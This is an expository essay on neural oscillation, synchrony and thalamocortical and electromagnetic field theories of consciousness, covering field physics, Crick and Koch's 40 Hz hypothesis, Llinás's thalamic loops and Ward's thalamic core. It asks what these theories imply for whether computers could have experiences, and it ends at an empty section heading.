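# Oscillation, synchrony and electromagnetic field theories of consciousness, and what they imply for computers

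## Brain rhythms, brain fields and the identity claim

Consciousness here means experience. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Oscillation, synchrony and electromagnetic field theories of consciousness tie experience to a particular physical process in the brain. Some theorists choose a neural oscillation, which is a rhythmic rise and fall in the activity of many neurons. Others choose the two-way circuit between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, or waves that travel across the cortex. Still others choose the endogenous field, the electromagnetic field that the brain's own currents produce.

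Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, counted 29 theories of consciousness in articles from 2007 to 2017. One of the most discussed, global workspace theory, explains consciousness by what a brain does with information, which is to broadcast a selected item to many specialized systems at once. It doesn't specify what the broadcasting system has to be made of. Theories that explain consciousness by a brain rhythm or an electromagnetic field seem to specify at least part of this, and several of their defenders conclude that an ordinary computer could copy everything the brain computes and still feel nothing. Judging that conclusion requires a little physics, mainly about where the brain's field comes from, and some familiarity with an old dispute in the philosophy of mind.

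### How membrane currents make a field

A neuron is a small volume of salty fluid inside a thin, poorly conducting membrane, with more salty fluid outside. At a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on the next, a chemical signal opens channels in the membrane. If the synapse is excitatory, positive ions flow into the cell there, and physiologists call that spot a sink. Charge cannot build up inside the cell for long, so an equal current leaves through the membrane somewhere else, at a source. The circuit closes through the fluid outside, and because that fluid resists the flow, the voltage there differs from place to place.

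Every current across every membrane contributes to this outside voltage (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012, *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*). Synaptic currents usually contribute most, because they last long enough to overlap. An action potential, the pulse that a neuron sends down its output fiber, involves stronger currents, but it lasts less than two milliseconds, and neighboring cells rarely fire that close together.

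The size of the effect follows from the conservation of current and Ohm's law. Suppose a single point source pushes a current I into a large uniform medium of conductivity σ. The current spreads equally in all directions, so at distance r it crosses a sphere of area 4πr² with a density of I/(4πr²). Dividing by σ gives the electric field there, I/(4πσr²), and adding up the field from far away down to r gives a potential of I/(4πσr). Potentials from several sources simply add. For currents I_k at positions r_k, with sinks as negative currents, the potential at a point r is

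V(r) = (1/4πσ) Σ I_k / |r − r_k|

where |r − r_k| is the distance from the k-th source. The electric field at any place is the slope of this potential with the sign reversed, in volts per meter.

Nunez, Nunez and Srinivasan (2019), in *Multi-Scale Neural Sources of EEG*, work through an example. Cortex has a resistivity (the inverse of σ) of about 3,000 ohm-millimeters, so a lone source of 4π microamperes produces 3,000 microvolts at 1 millimeter. This current simplifies the arithmetic, but it is about a million times what one synapse passes, and every real source has a sink. Adding an equal sink a tenth of a millimeter behind the source reduces the potential at 1 millimeter from 3,000 microvolts to about 270, and at 10 millimeters from 300 to about 3. The potential from a lone source is therefore inversely proportional to distance, while the potential from a source and sink close together,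 a dipole, is roughly inversely proportional to the square of distance.

The formula is an idealization, since brain tissue has boundaries and its conductivity varies with place and direction. Buzsáki and colleagues report that experimenters still disagree about how much it varies, but nobody disputes the general picture, which shows why anatomy matters. Pyramidal cells, the most common type in the cortex, have a long input branch that keeps sinks and sources well apart, and the branches of neighboring cells run parallel, so their fields add. In cells whose branches spread evenly in all directions, such as the thalamic cells that project to the cortex, sinks surround the sources, so little of the field extends beyond the cell when several branches are active at once.

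Nunez and colleagues avoid the word "electromagnetic" because the electric and magnetic fields are uncoupled at the low frequencies of brain activity, so one can calculate either without the other. In the formula, V at any moment depends only on the currents flowing at that moment, whereas a radio wave keeps travelling after it leaves its antenna. Field theorists still use the word, which does no harm as long as nobody takes it to mean that the brain's field can persist without the currents.

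### What the instruments record

A fine electrode inside the cortex records the local field potential, mostly from synaptic currents within a tenth of a millimeter to a millimeter of its tip. In patients with epilepsy, surgeons can also lay a grid of electrodes directly on the cortex to record the electrocorticogram, with each contact sampling perhaps 1 to 20 cubic millimeters of tissue. The electroencephalogram (EEG) comes from electrodes on the scalp. Nunez and colleagues estimate that each scalp electrode averages over 10 to 50 square centimeters of cortex, containing roughly 100 million to a billion neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field of the same currents just outside the head. That field is typically about 50 million to 5 billion times weaker than the Earth's, but tissue distorts it less than it does the electric signal.

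A single cell contributes very little to the voltage measured at the scalp. In *Electric Brain Signals*, Halnes, Ness and colleagues simulated one pyramidal cell for a fifth of a second while it received input and fired. The voltage across its membrane swung by tens of millivolts, and just outside the cell the action potential appeared as a spike of roughly 100 microvolts. The cell contributed around half a microvolt to the local field potential and around a tenth of a nanovolt to the EEG, about a millionth of the spike's size.

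EEG therefore records the combined activity of large groups of neurons, and only those whose currents do not cancel. Nunez and colleagues give the example of shunting inhibition, in which the transmitter GABA damps a neuron's response. The neurons are strongly active but produce hardly any field. It is also impossible to identify a unique set of sources from a scalp reading, because infinitely many arrangements would give the same reading. Scalp EEG is thus a blurred and partial measurement of the field inside the brain, which is what field theories are about.

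### Frequency, phase and synchrony

The frequency of an oscillation is its number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz), and its amplitude is the height of the swing. Its phase is its position within the cycle at a given moment, expressed as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Much of the literature on consciousness concerns the gamma band, roughly 30 to 80 Hz, often called "40 Hz". At 40 Hz a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a delay of 10 milliseconds shifts the phase by 144 degrees, compared with only 36 degrees at 10 Hz. Distant areas therefore need very precise timing to synchronize in the gamma band.

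Two rhythms are in synchrony when the difference between their phases stays stable, even if that difference isn't zero. Two rhythms are as synchronous when one always peaks a quarter of a cycle after the other as when they peak together.

A common measure of this is the phase-locking value. The experimenter records both signals on N occasions and notes the phase difference φ1 − φ2 each time. Each difference becomes an arrow of length one that points in the direction of that angle. The phase-locking value is the length of the average arrow:

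PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ1 − φ2))|

Here exp(iθ) is standard notation for the arrow at angle θ, with a horizontal part of cos θ and a vertical part of sin θ. Suppose four trials give differences of 80, 90, 90 and 100 degrees. The horizontal parts are 0.17, 0, 0 and −0.17, which sum to 0. The vertical parts are 0.985, 1, 1 and 0.985, which sum to 3.97. Dividing by four gives 0.99, which means almost perfect locking at a lag of a quarter cycle. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* (Bastos and Schoffelen, 2016) gives the opposite case, with differences of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The arrows point right, up, left and down, so they cancel and the value is 0.

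A high value does not prove that two groups of neurons interact. With few trials, random arrows seldom cancel completely, so unrelated signals typically give a value of about 1/√N for N trials, which is 0.5 for four trials and still 0.1 for a hundred. The spread of current through tissue is a worse problem, because a single source can reach both electrodes and produce a steady phase difference of zero between them. Buzsáki and colleagues give the example of patients who have lost one hemisphere to surgery, in whom electrodes over the missing side still pick up brain activity.

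### Why synchrony makes fields strong

The strength of the field also depends on how the arrows add up. Take 10,000 equal sources, each of which contributes an oscillation of one unit at some point in the tissue. If they are all in phase, the total is 10,000 units. If their phases are random, most of the contributions cancel. The square of the total is then the sum of a one for each source and a term cos(φ_j − φ_k) for every ordered pair of different sources. These cosines average to zero, so the squared total averages 10,000, and the typical total is its square root, 100. The same sources, equally active, therefore produce a field a hundred times weaker when their phases are random. A group of 100 sources in phase produces about as strong a field as the other 9,900 with random phases.

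Even an average correlation of 0.01 between any two of the sources raises the squared total to about a million and the amplitude to about 1,000. Brake, Duc and colleagues (2024) made the calculation for a more realistic cortex, using detailed model neurons and a realistic head, in *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend*. In their simulations, 16 billion uncorrelated neurons did not produce a detectable EEG under any plausible settings, and the signal was about four orders of magnitude weaker than in real recordings. Correlations between nearby cells that peaked at only 0.06 to 0.12 were enough to close the gap.

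In their model, correlated activity did not have to be rhythmic. A network without any oscillation, in which each spike triggered on average 0.98 further spikes, could drive neighboring cells to a correlation of 0.18 if the synapses were favorably placed. A strong field is therefore good evidence that neurons are acting together, though not necessarily in a rhythm.

Synchrony can also occur without a strong field. Two equal sources half a cycle apart on every trial have a phase-locking value of 1, but their fields cancel at a distance. Anatomy alone does not guarantee a strong field either. The cerebellum has regular layers but generates very small fields, which Buzsáki and colleagues attribute to its mostly local processing. It produces large signals when it receives synchronous input from outside. A theory that equates experience with synchrony therefore does not pick out the same brain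 events as one that equates it with the field, even if a single EEG recording seems to support both.

### Identity theory and functionalism

In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that a sensation is a brain process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. The lightning and the discharge are a single event described in two ways, rather than a cause and effect or two events that occur together. People could recognize lightning long before they knew about electricity, and in the same way a person can know her pain without knowing any neuroscience, even if the pain is a brain process. Smart preferred identity to mere correlation largely because it was simpler. If sensations were something more than brain processes, science would need special laws to connect the two, and those laws would be unlike any others in physics.

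Philosophers now call this position type identity theory. It holds that each kind of experience is identical to a kind of physical state. Their standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibers, though this oversimplifies the neuroscience.

Hilary Putnam raised the classic objection to identity theory in the 1960s. If pain is a physical and chemical state of the mammalian brain, nothing without that state can be in pain. But an octopus, whose nervous system evolved separately, seems capable of pain, and a creature with a different chemistry might be too. The identity theorist has to find one physical state that every creature in pain has and that nothing else has. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He argued that mental states are multiply realizable, meaning that different physical states can realize the same mental state, just as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time.

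On this view, the different realizations of pain share a causal role. Damage to the body causes pain, and pain makes whoever feels it withdraw, complain and want it to stop. Functionalism is the view that such a role defines a mental state, regardless of what plays that role. Computational functionalism adds that the role is a computation, so anything that runs the right program has the corresponding experience.

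Identity theorists can reply that octopus pain and human pain are two different things with a shared name. They can also look for a physical kind broader than Putnam's examples suggested. Rhythms and fields are attractive candidates because an octopus could have the relevant oscillation or field pattern. A suitably built machine could have it too. Such a theory is still substrate-bound, meaning that running the right computation is not enough for experience without a particular physical property. However, that property need not be biological.

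### Sign, mechanism or the thing itself

People who write about rhythms, fields and consciousness often conflate three claims. One is that the rhythm is a sign of consciousness, present when experience is present and altered or absent otherwise. An anesthetist can use such a sign without knowing why it works. Brake and colleagues recorded people's EEG as the anesthetic propofol took effect, and corrected for the drug's direct influence on synaptic currents, which changes the EEG even if no brain rhythm changes. After the correction, power in delta, the slowest of the standard rhythms, still rose within seconds of the loss of consciousness. This result doesn't imply that unconsciousness is a delta wave. Much of the research on neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal neuronal mechanisms sufficient for a given experience, also starts from correlations.

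A stronger claim is that the rhythm is a mechanism that helps produce experience. Bastos and Schoffelen describe the hypothesis behind much of this work, which is that a rhythm reflects neurons becoming more and less excitable together, and that information may pass between two areas more easily when their rhythms are in synchrony. The rhythm would then help control the flow of information between areas. A field could also have a function if it influences neurons. Buzsáki and colleagues ask whether it does, or whether it is like the heartbeat, useful for diagnosis but otherwise a by-product. A functionalist can accept either mechanism, because something else might perform the same function in a different system. Concluding that computers can't be conscious requires the further claim that only this physical process can produce experience.

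Of the three claims, only the identity claim makes a theory substrate-bound without such an addition. If an experience is identical to a certain rhythm or field pattern, then anything that lacks the pattern lacks the experience, however accurately it reproduces the pattern's causes and effects. Similarly, a program can calculate every detail of a lightning bolt without producing a discharge in the computer.

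The identity claim also has to be specific. In *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, Hales and Ericson (2022) argue that above the scale of the atomic nucleus, and with gravity negligible, a brain contains nothing but electromagnetic fields, so every proposed correlate of consciousness is electromagnetic. On their account, the same is true of cars, computers and food. They say that this is not yet a theory of consciousness, and it cannot by itself distinguish a brain from a chip. To do that, a theorist has to say which electromagnetic pattern is the experience and why a chip does not have it.

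Experiments can help show whether a brain rhythm is a mechanism of experience or only a sign of it, by disturbing the rhythm, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether experience changes. It is much less clear what experiment could show whether the rhythm is experience itself or only a mechanism for it. In a healthy brain, the physical process and the causal role it plays always occur together. A system with the role but without the process would be informative, but the obvious candidate is a computer, and whether to believe a computer's reports of experience is exactly what is in dispute. Identity theorists therefore tend to argue from simplicity, as Smart did, or from what the identity would explain.

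Would a conventional chip running brain-equivalent software have experiences, or would it lack the physical property that experience consists in? A conventional chip here is a clocked digital processor that stores its states as binary numbers and is designed to suppress stray electrical influence. Brain-equivalent software is a program that reproduces the brain's input-output behavior and its internal causal steps at some chosen level of detail.

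## Synchronous firing and thalamocortical rhythms as the basis of experience

Rhythmic firing at about 40 Hz is probably the best-known candidate for a physical property that experience consists in. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990) that when a person becomes aware of an object, the neurons that respond to its features fire together at roughly this rate. Around the same time, the physiologist Rodolfo Llinás was developing a different account, in which a 40 Hz rhythm links the thalamus to the cortex. Both accounts are worded more cautiously than their reputation as theories that equate consciousness with an oscillation would suggest. This matters for computers because, if the rhythm only performs a function, a computer might perform the same function in another way.

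### The binding problem

The visual cortex of a macaque has perhaps two dozen distinct, specialized areas. Neurons in area MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and neurons in V4 mostly to color and shape. Crick and Koch noted that nobody had found an area whose neurons correspond to everything a person sees. When someone watches a friend talk, neurons in different places respond to the movement of the face, its color and the sound of the words, yet the viewer sees and hears one person. The binding problem is how features processed in different parts of the brain come to belong to one experience.

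A brain could in principle have a separate neuron for every combination of features, but it would need a very large number of them. If it distinguishes 1,000 shapes and 20 values each of color, depth, orientation, direction of motion and position, it would need 1,000 × 20⁵, or 3.2 billion, neurons to cover every combination, compared with 1,100 to cover every single feature. Crick and Koch accept that some combinations have their own neurons. Genes and early development produce cells that respond to a line, which in effect bind a set of points, and long practice probably does something similar for the letters of the alphabet. New combinations are harder to explain this way, because people can see them without any practice.

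Having one neuron or group of neurons per feature requires fewer neurons, but it is ambiguous. A red circle next to a green square activates the groups for red, green, circle and square, and so does a green circle next to a red square. Position could help to distinguish the two scenes, but neurons in the higher visual areas respond to large parts of the visual field, so their activity alone gives little information about where a feature is.

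### Timing as a label

Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist of neural networks, proposed in the 1980s that the brain uses the timing of neural firing to sort features into objects. In his scheme, neurons that respond to features of the same object fire at the same moment, and neurons that respond to another object fire at a different moment. This requires only correlated firing, but Crick and Koch explain that oscillations seem to be the easiest way to produce it.

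In a 40 Hz rhythm, for example, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, and every group could fire once per cycle. The groups for one object would fire at the start of the cycle, and those for the other object would fire half a cycle later.

| Group responding to | Firing times for a red circle and a green square (ms) | Firing times for a green circle and a red square (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
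| Circle | 0, 25, 50 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 |
| Green | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 |
| Square | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 | 0, 25, 50 |

The same groups of neurons are active in both scenes and fire at the same rates, so only the timing of their firing distinguishes one scene from the other.

The label is useful only if other neurons respond to it. Consider a cell that receives one spike from the red group and one from the circle group in each 25-millisecond cycle. Suppose each spike raises the cell's voltage by one unit, the rise decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires when its voltage reaches 1.8 units. With the voltage left over from earlier cycles, spikes that coincide bring the cell to 2/(1 − e^−2.5), or 2.18 units, so it fires. The same number of spikes arriving half a cycle apart bring it only to (1 + e^−1.25)/(1 − e^−2.5), or 1.40 units, so it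 does not fire. The cell therefore fires in response to a red circle but not to a green circle beside a red square.

These values are only illustrative, but any such scheme has a limited capacity. If objects are spaced evenly across the cycle, this cell can keep five apart. With six, the intervals shrink to about 4 milliseconds, and red from one object followed by the circle from the next raises the voltage to 1.81, which produces a false match. Crick and Koch thought such a limit might explain why people can attend to so few things at once.

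Binding of this kind needs more than a stable phase relation. In the first scene, the red and square groups always fire half a cycle apart, so their phase-locking value is 1, the same as for red and circle. The features of one object need a phase difference close to zero, and different objects need different phases or frequencies. Crick and Koch left several questions to experimenters, including whether the brain runs multiple phases or frequencies at once.

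Von der Malsburg also suggested that synapses between neurons that fire together strengthen within a fraction of a second, which would help a newly formed group hold together. As of 1990, nobody had observed such a rapid change.

Crick and Koch report von der Malsburg's hypothesis as the view that "binding means the temporarily correlated firing of the neurons involved". This reads as an identity claim about binding, which is an operation on information. A program could perform it by attaching the number 1 to red and circle and the number 2 to green and square. To conclude that the program would feel nothing, one needs a further premise about experience, which von der Malsburg's proposal doesn't supply.

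### The recordings from cat visual cortex

In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues published recordings that seemed to show neurons firing in synchrony. They placed electrodes in the primary visual cortex of lightly anesthetized cats and moved bars of light across the animals' field of view. When a suitably oriented bar passed, the local field potential and the firing of nearby neurons both began to oscillate at about 40 Hz, with the spikes clustered near the negative peak of each wave.

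Pairs of neurons some distance apart often oscillated at the same frequency, with no measurable phase shift, when both were responding to the same bar. The experimenters also recorded from two sites 7 millimeters apart, comparing one moving bar that stimulated both sites with two shorter bars that moved separately. In Crick and Koch's summary, the oscillations at the two sites, at about 50 Hz, were much more strongly correlated for the single bar. A neuron in this area responds to edges in only a tiny part of the visual field, so each site had a similar stimulus in both conditions. The main difference was whether the two pieces belonged to one object, which is the information a binding label has to carry.

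The absence of a phase shift needs explaining, since signals take time to travel. If one site drove the other with a delay of 5 milliseconds, the second would lag by 90 degrees at 50 Hz. A third structure could keep the two sites in phase by driving both with equal delays. A mathematical analysis by Daniel Kammen, Philip Holmes and Koch showed that a set of oscillators locks in phase very quickly if a central unit sends feedback to all of them, and much more slowly if the influence has to pass along a chain. Crick and Koch named two structures that might be the central unit: the thalamus and the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex with connections to almost all of it.

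The recordings are better evidence about grouping than about experience. Only some of the active neurons oscillated, and Crick and Koch concede that nobody knew what state of awareness the anesthetized cats were in. They mention similar oscillations in alert cats to show that the anesthetic did not cause them. But if the anesthetized cats experienced nothing, neurons responding to different parts of a bar can fire in synchrony without the cat seeing it.

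### Crick and Koch's hypothesis

Crick and Koch built a theory of visual awareness on these findings. In their theory, attention first selects a location, perhaps using a map in the thalamus that registers how conspicuous each part of the scene is. Feedback then makes the neurons responding to the object there, in areas such as V1, V4 and MT, fire in synchrony at 40 to 70 Hz. Spikes that arrive together affect a receiving neuron more than the same number of scattered spikes, so these neurons gain influence over the rest of the brain. The object then enters working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds. Crick and Koch were drawn to the idea that the oscillation itself switches this memory on, though they admitted that no experiment supported it.

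Much of the theory's appeal comes from how well synchrony matches awareness. A person is aware of one scene, although the neurons involved are scattered over the cortex, and synchrony connects scattered neurons without bringing their signals together in one place. People can be aware of combinations that nobody has seen before, and neurons can synchronize without special wiring for each new combination. Crick and Koch estimate that it takes 50 to 250 milliseconds to become conscious of something simple, which is long enough for two to ten cycles at 40 Hz. An identity theorist could argue, much as Smart did about sensations and brain processes, that the simplest explanation of this match is that synchrony and awareness are the same thing.

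Crick and Koch did not make that argument. Their basic hypothesis was that consciousness is "correlated with a special type of activity" in some of the neurons of the cortex and associated structures, and a few sentences later they wrote that it "corresponds to a particular type of activity in a transient set of neurons". An identity theorist could accept both statements, but neither is a claim of identity. Crick and Koch mostly describe the functions of the oscillations, which are to bind features, strengthen signals and perhaps activate memory. They write that the oscillations "do not themselves encode additional information", except by joining pieces of information that the brain already has.

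Crick and Koch's 1990 theory also allows for experience without 40 Hz synchrony. They worried that a spotlight of attention moving from object to object would produce something like tunnel vision, so they suggested, very tentatively, a second and briefer form of awareness that takes in many features at once. This "fleeting awareness" would contain only features that the brain has already bound through genes, development or long practice, so it would not need the 40 Hz mechanism. If it exists, visual experience does not always consist in 40 Hz synchrony.

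They also complained that comparisons between brains and digital computers had distorted psychology, because a model made of files and buffers is a poor guide to neurons. At the end of the article, they speculated that consciousness seems so mysterious because we have no experience of machines with complex, rapidly changing and highly parallel activity. Once people can build such machines and understand them in detail, much of the mystery may disappear. This suggests they did not think the relevant property was limited to living tissue.

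### What Crick and Koch withdrew

Crick and Koch (2003) gave up the strongest part of their 1990 hypothesis, writing that they "no longer think" that synchronized firing, such as 40 Hz oscillation, "is a sufficient condition for the NCC", the neural correlate of consciousness. In their new framework, neurons form coalitions whose members excite one another, and the coalitions compete. The winning coalition sustains itself for a while, and the person is conscious of its content.

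In this framework synchrony mainly helps a coalition that is still forming. Spikes that arrive together are more effective, so a synchronized coalition has an advantage over its rivals even if its neurons fire no more often. A coalition that has already won may be able to persist without synchrony. Crick and Koch add that a very simple stimulus, such as a single bar in an otherwise empty field, may meet no serious competition and so may not cause any synchronized firing.

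The example is awkward because a single moving bar produced the strongest synchrony in the cats. Crick and Koch do not try to reconcile the example with this result, and say only that the extent and significance of synchronized firing remain controversial. Anesthesia may partly explain the discrepancy, or synchrony in the primary visual cortex may have more to do with the continuity of an edge than with competition for awareness.

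The new framework also gives a different answer to the binding problem. Features belong to the same object if the neurons for them belong to the same coalition. This alone does not distinguish the red circle from the green square, since something still has to determine that red supports circle and not square. The framework explains this by selection. Crick and Koch hold that two objects can be conscious together if their coalitions have no very active parts in common. If the coalitions do overlap, attention favors one of them. Once only one object's features remain strongly active, the brain does not need a phase label to show which features belong together.

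If synchrony is not sufficient for experience, it cannot be identical with experience. If pain is the firing of C-fibers, then every firing of C-fibers is a pain, and if experience is 40 Hz synchrony, then every episode of that synchrony is an experience. Crick and Koch also cast doubt on whether synchrony is necessary, since they allow that a winning coalition may continue without it. That leaves synchrony as a mechanism that makes it easier for some contents to become conscious. They mention it again only as one of several things that might be special about activity that crosses the threshold of consciousness, along with a sustained high firing rate, firing in bursts and firing by a special type of cell. The 40 Hz proposal had been losing ground even before they withdrew it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) remarked in *On the Search for the NCC*, which first appeared in 1998, that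 it had "faded away a little".

### Llinás's two thalamic loops

Crick and Koch had mentioned the thalamus as one place that might coordinate the brain's rhythms. In Llinás's theory, it is half of the system. The thalamus consists of many nuclei, or clusters of neurons, and signals from every sense except smell pass through it on the way to the cortex. Some of these clusters, called specific nuclei, each serve a particular sense or function. The lateral geniculate nucleus, for instance, passes signals from the retina to the primary visual cortex. Nonspecific nuclei, chiefly the intralaminar nuclei, send fibers to large parts of the cortex and do not carry the details of any one sense. The cortex sends fibers back to both kinds, forming two-way circuits called thalamocortical loops.

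On Llinás's account, experience depends on fast oscillations in the thalamus and cortex, where neurons have electrical properties of their own that make them prone to oscillate when something raises their voltage. A sound excites the specific nucleus for hearing, and the loop between that nucleus and the auditory cortex begins to resonate at about 40 Hz. If a lamp lights up at the same time, the visual loop does the same. Which specific loops resonate, and which cortical cells take part, determines the content of the experience. The nonspecific loop also oscillates at about 40 Hz, and because it reaches so much of the cortex, it gives the auditory and visual loops a common rhythm. This rhythm provides the context in which the sound and the light can belong to one experience.

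The two kinds of input meet on pyramidal cells. The specific input arrives mainly in the middle layers of the cortex, and the nonspecific input arrives near the surface, at the far end of the cell's long apical dendrite. If the two coincide to within a few milliseconds, they add up and the cell responds strongly. Its output goes back to the thalamus and helps keep both loops going. In each cycle, the cells that respond most are those whose specific input coincides with the common rhythm. Llinás thinks this coincidence joins their contents into one experience, so that the sound and the light become parts of the same moment even if the auditory and visual areas never exchange a signal.

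Other theorists also give the apical dendrite a special role. Crick and Koch tentatively distinguished driving inputs, which make a neuron fire and mostly reach its lower branches, from modulating inputs, which adjust its response and include fibers from the intralaminar nuclei. In their apical dendrite theory, which Sattin and colleagues include in their survey, David LaBerge and Ray Kasevich go further and argue that pyramidal cells in the thalamocortical circuit matter for consciousness because their long dendrites produce a special kind of electrical activity.

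Llinás and von der Malsburg both write about binding, but they mean different things by it. Von der Malsburg's phase labels group features into objects, so that red goes with the circle rather than the square. Llinás's shared rhythm joins everything present at one moment, including both the circle and the square, into a single experience. One rhythm can't easily do both. If the circle's neurons fire half a cycle before the square's, the two groups can't both coincide with the same nonspecific thalamic pulse. Either the circle and the square alternate in experience, or the time window for coincidence is wide enough to include both, and a cell that detects coincidences within that window can no longer distinguish the two objects.

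### Waking, dreaming and deep sleep

The main human evidence for the theory comes from magnetoencephalography. Llinás and Ribary (1993), in *Coherent 40-Hz oscillation characterizes dream state in humans*, recorded the magnetic activity of five healthy adults who were awake, in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, or in delta sleep, the deep sleep with large slow waves. They also examined whether a sensory stimulus reset the 40 Hz rhythm, meaning that it moved the rhythm to the same phase each time, whatever its phase had been before. After a reset, the peaks line up from trial to trial and remain when the trials are averaged. Without a reset, averaging largely cancels the rhythm.

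| State | Coherent 40 Hz activity | Does a stimulus reset it? |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Large | Yes |
| REM sleep | Large | No |
| Delta sleep | Much reduced | No |

The study is valuable because it compares waking with REM sleep. A sleeper in REM responds very little to the outside world but often has rich experiences. If the 40 Hz rhythm merely reflected the processing of sights and sounds, it should be weak in REM sleep, but it was as prominent as in waking people. However, the stimulus no longer influenced the rhythm. Llinás's theory explains both results by proposing that the loops that produce waking experience keep running in a dream, but the senses no longer set their timing.

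In both waking and REM sleep, the rhythm's phase shifted between the front and back of the head by up to 12 or 13 milliseconds. At 40 Hz, a shift that large is half a cycle, so the rhythm peaked at one end of the head when it was near its lowest point at the other. The cats' neurons, in contrast, had no measurable phase shift over 7 millimeters. Llinás and Ribary's result still counts as synchrony because the phase difference was stable. But if this rhythm is the basis of experience, it has to reach distant parts of the cortex at different times, and a single experience has to span the delay.

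Magnetoencephalography also could not show where the rhythm came from, because it mostly detects currents in the cortex. The thalamus is far from the sensors, and its projecting cells produce little field outside themselves. Llinás and Ribary therefore say that the rhythm is "probably resultant from" resonance between the specific and nonspecific loops. The recordings fit that explanation, but a rhythm that arose entirely within the cortex might look the same from outside the head.

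Waking, REM sleep and delta sleep also differ in much besides 40 Hz activity, including the chemicals that regulate the whole brain. The reduction in 40 Hz activity during deep sleep is also less clear-cut than it appears. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* describes work by Mircea Steriade and colleagues, who found synchronized fast rhythms during the active phases of slow-wave sleep and concluded that they are a general feature of excited neurons, not specific to waking. *High frequency oscillations in human and monkey neocortex* reports recordings from inside the cortex in which fast rhythms were most coherent over several millimeters during slow-wave sleep. These findings needn't contradict those of Llinás and Ribary, because a sensor outside the head sums the activity of a large area and can miss synchrony confined to small patches. But they mean that an identity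 theorist would have to specify how far the synchrony must extend.

Llinás and Ribary propose that the 40 Hz rhythm is "a correlate of cognition", or a sign of it. They also make a stronger claim, that the specific loops give cognition its content while a nonspecific loop supplies the timing "required for the unity of cognitive experience". This claim describes a mechanism, but they don't say that the experience is the resonance. The mechanism could be indispensable in a human brain without being the only possible way to unify an experience.

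Two decades later, Llinás still described the oscillations in physiological terms. In *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function*, a historical review, he writes that they "may be used in intercellular communication" and in regulating conditions inside the cell. He also argues that 40 Hz oscillation is necessary for cognition, because deleting a certain type of calcium channel abolishes the oscillation and leaves no cognitive function at all. But calcium channels do many things in neurons, so deleting them does not isolate the effect of losing the rhythm. Some of his other evidence, such as 40 Hz activity in a predator stalking its prey and in people preparing for a complicated task, could reflect close attention as easily as experience.

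### Ward's thalamic dynamic core

Llinás locates experience in an exchange between the thalamus and cortex, but the psychologist Lawrence Ward locates its immediate basis in the thalamus alone. In *The thalamic dynamic core theory of conscious experience* (2011), he proposes that consciousness "arises from synchronized activity in dendrites of neurons in dorsal thalamic nuclei", which include both the specific and the nonspecific nuclei. Ward attributes the synchrony mainly to the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory cells that surrounds much of the dorsal thalamus. These cells can produce synchrony because each one silences many thalamic cells at once, and the silenced cells tend to become active again together when the inhibition wears off.

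Ward's first argument is that people are conscious only of the results of cortical computations. A person sees that a cup is nearer than a plate but is not aware of the brain comparing the images from the two eyes. He sums this up in a lecture, *The Role of the Thalamus in Human Consciousness*, as "we experience results, not processes". Ward therefore looks for experience where the cortex sends its results. His second argument is that general anesthetics and the injuries that cause a vegetative state both take effect in the thalamus. The third is that the thalamus's two-way connections with the cortex suit it to a central role. He also cites studies that link neural synchrony with consciousness, particularly in binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different picture and the person sees them alternately.

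Ward's first argument does not show that the results of the brain's computations must reach the thalamus to become conscious. Crick and Koch also held that people are aware of the brain's best interpretation of a scene and not of the computations behind it, but they placed the relevant activity mainly in the cortex. A result can become conscious in the part of the brain that computed it or in another part of the cortex.

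Evidence from brain damage and anesthesia is also difficult to interpret. Decades earlier, some researchers had placed consciousness in a brainstem system because a brain cannot be awake without it. Crick and Koch compared this to mistaking a television's power supply for the part that makes it a television. The thalamus, too, could be necessary for consciousness without being its seat. They thought the cortex a better candidate because damage to a small part of it can remove one aspect of experience, such as the recognition of faces, and leave the rest. Ward can answer that such damage only stops the cortex from delivering one kind of result, so the evidence from cortical injuries also fits his theory, though it doesn't favor it.

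Closer To Truth's *Ward's Thalamic Dynamic Core and Min's Thalamic Reticular Gate* compares Ward's theory with physiologist Byoung-Kyong Min's. Min describes how the reticular nucleus might select and coordinate thalamocortical loops, whereas Ward focuses mainly on where the unified experience arises. In both accounts, the cortex supplies detailed content, and thalamic activity helps determine whether that content forms a single experience.

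Ward's 2011 wording is causal, since something that "arises from" synchronized activity is naturally taken to be its product. The Collège de France makes no stronger claim in its summary of *The role of the thalamus in human consciousness*, where it writes that consciousness "depends on synchronous neural activity in the dorsal thalamus". A functionalist could accept either sentence as a description of the human brain and add that another system might produce the same result without a thalamus.

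Ward and Guevara (2022) later proposed, in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, that the physical substrate of experience is the electromagnetic field produced by charges moving in the brain, a step that Crick, Koch and Llinás did not take in these works. In mammals, they argue, the critical field comes from part of the thalamus. Synchrony still matters in their theory because it makes fields strong, but the field must also be integrated and complex. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, a review, explains that Ward and Guevara had to account for epileptic seizures, in which neurons fire in powerful synchrony while the patient is unconscious. Their choice of the thalamus also creates a difficulty, because its projecting cells have a shape that keeps a neuron's field from extending far beyond the cell.

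## Traveling waves and analog computation as the basis of experience

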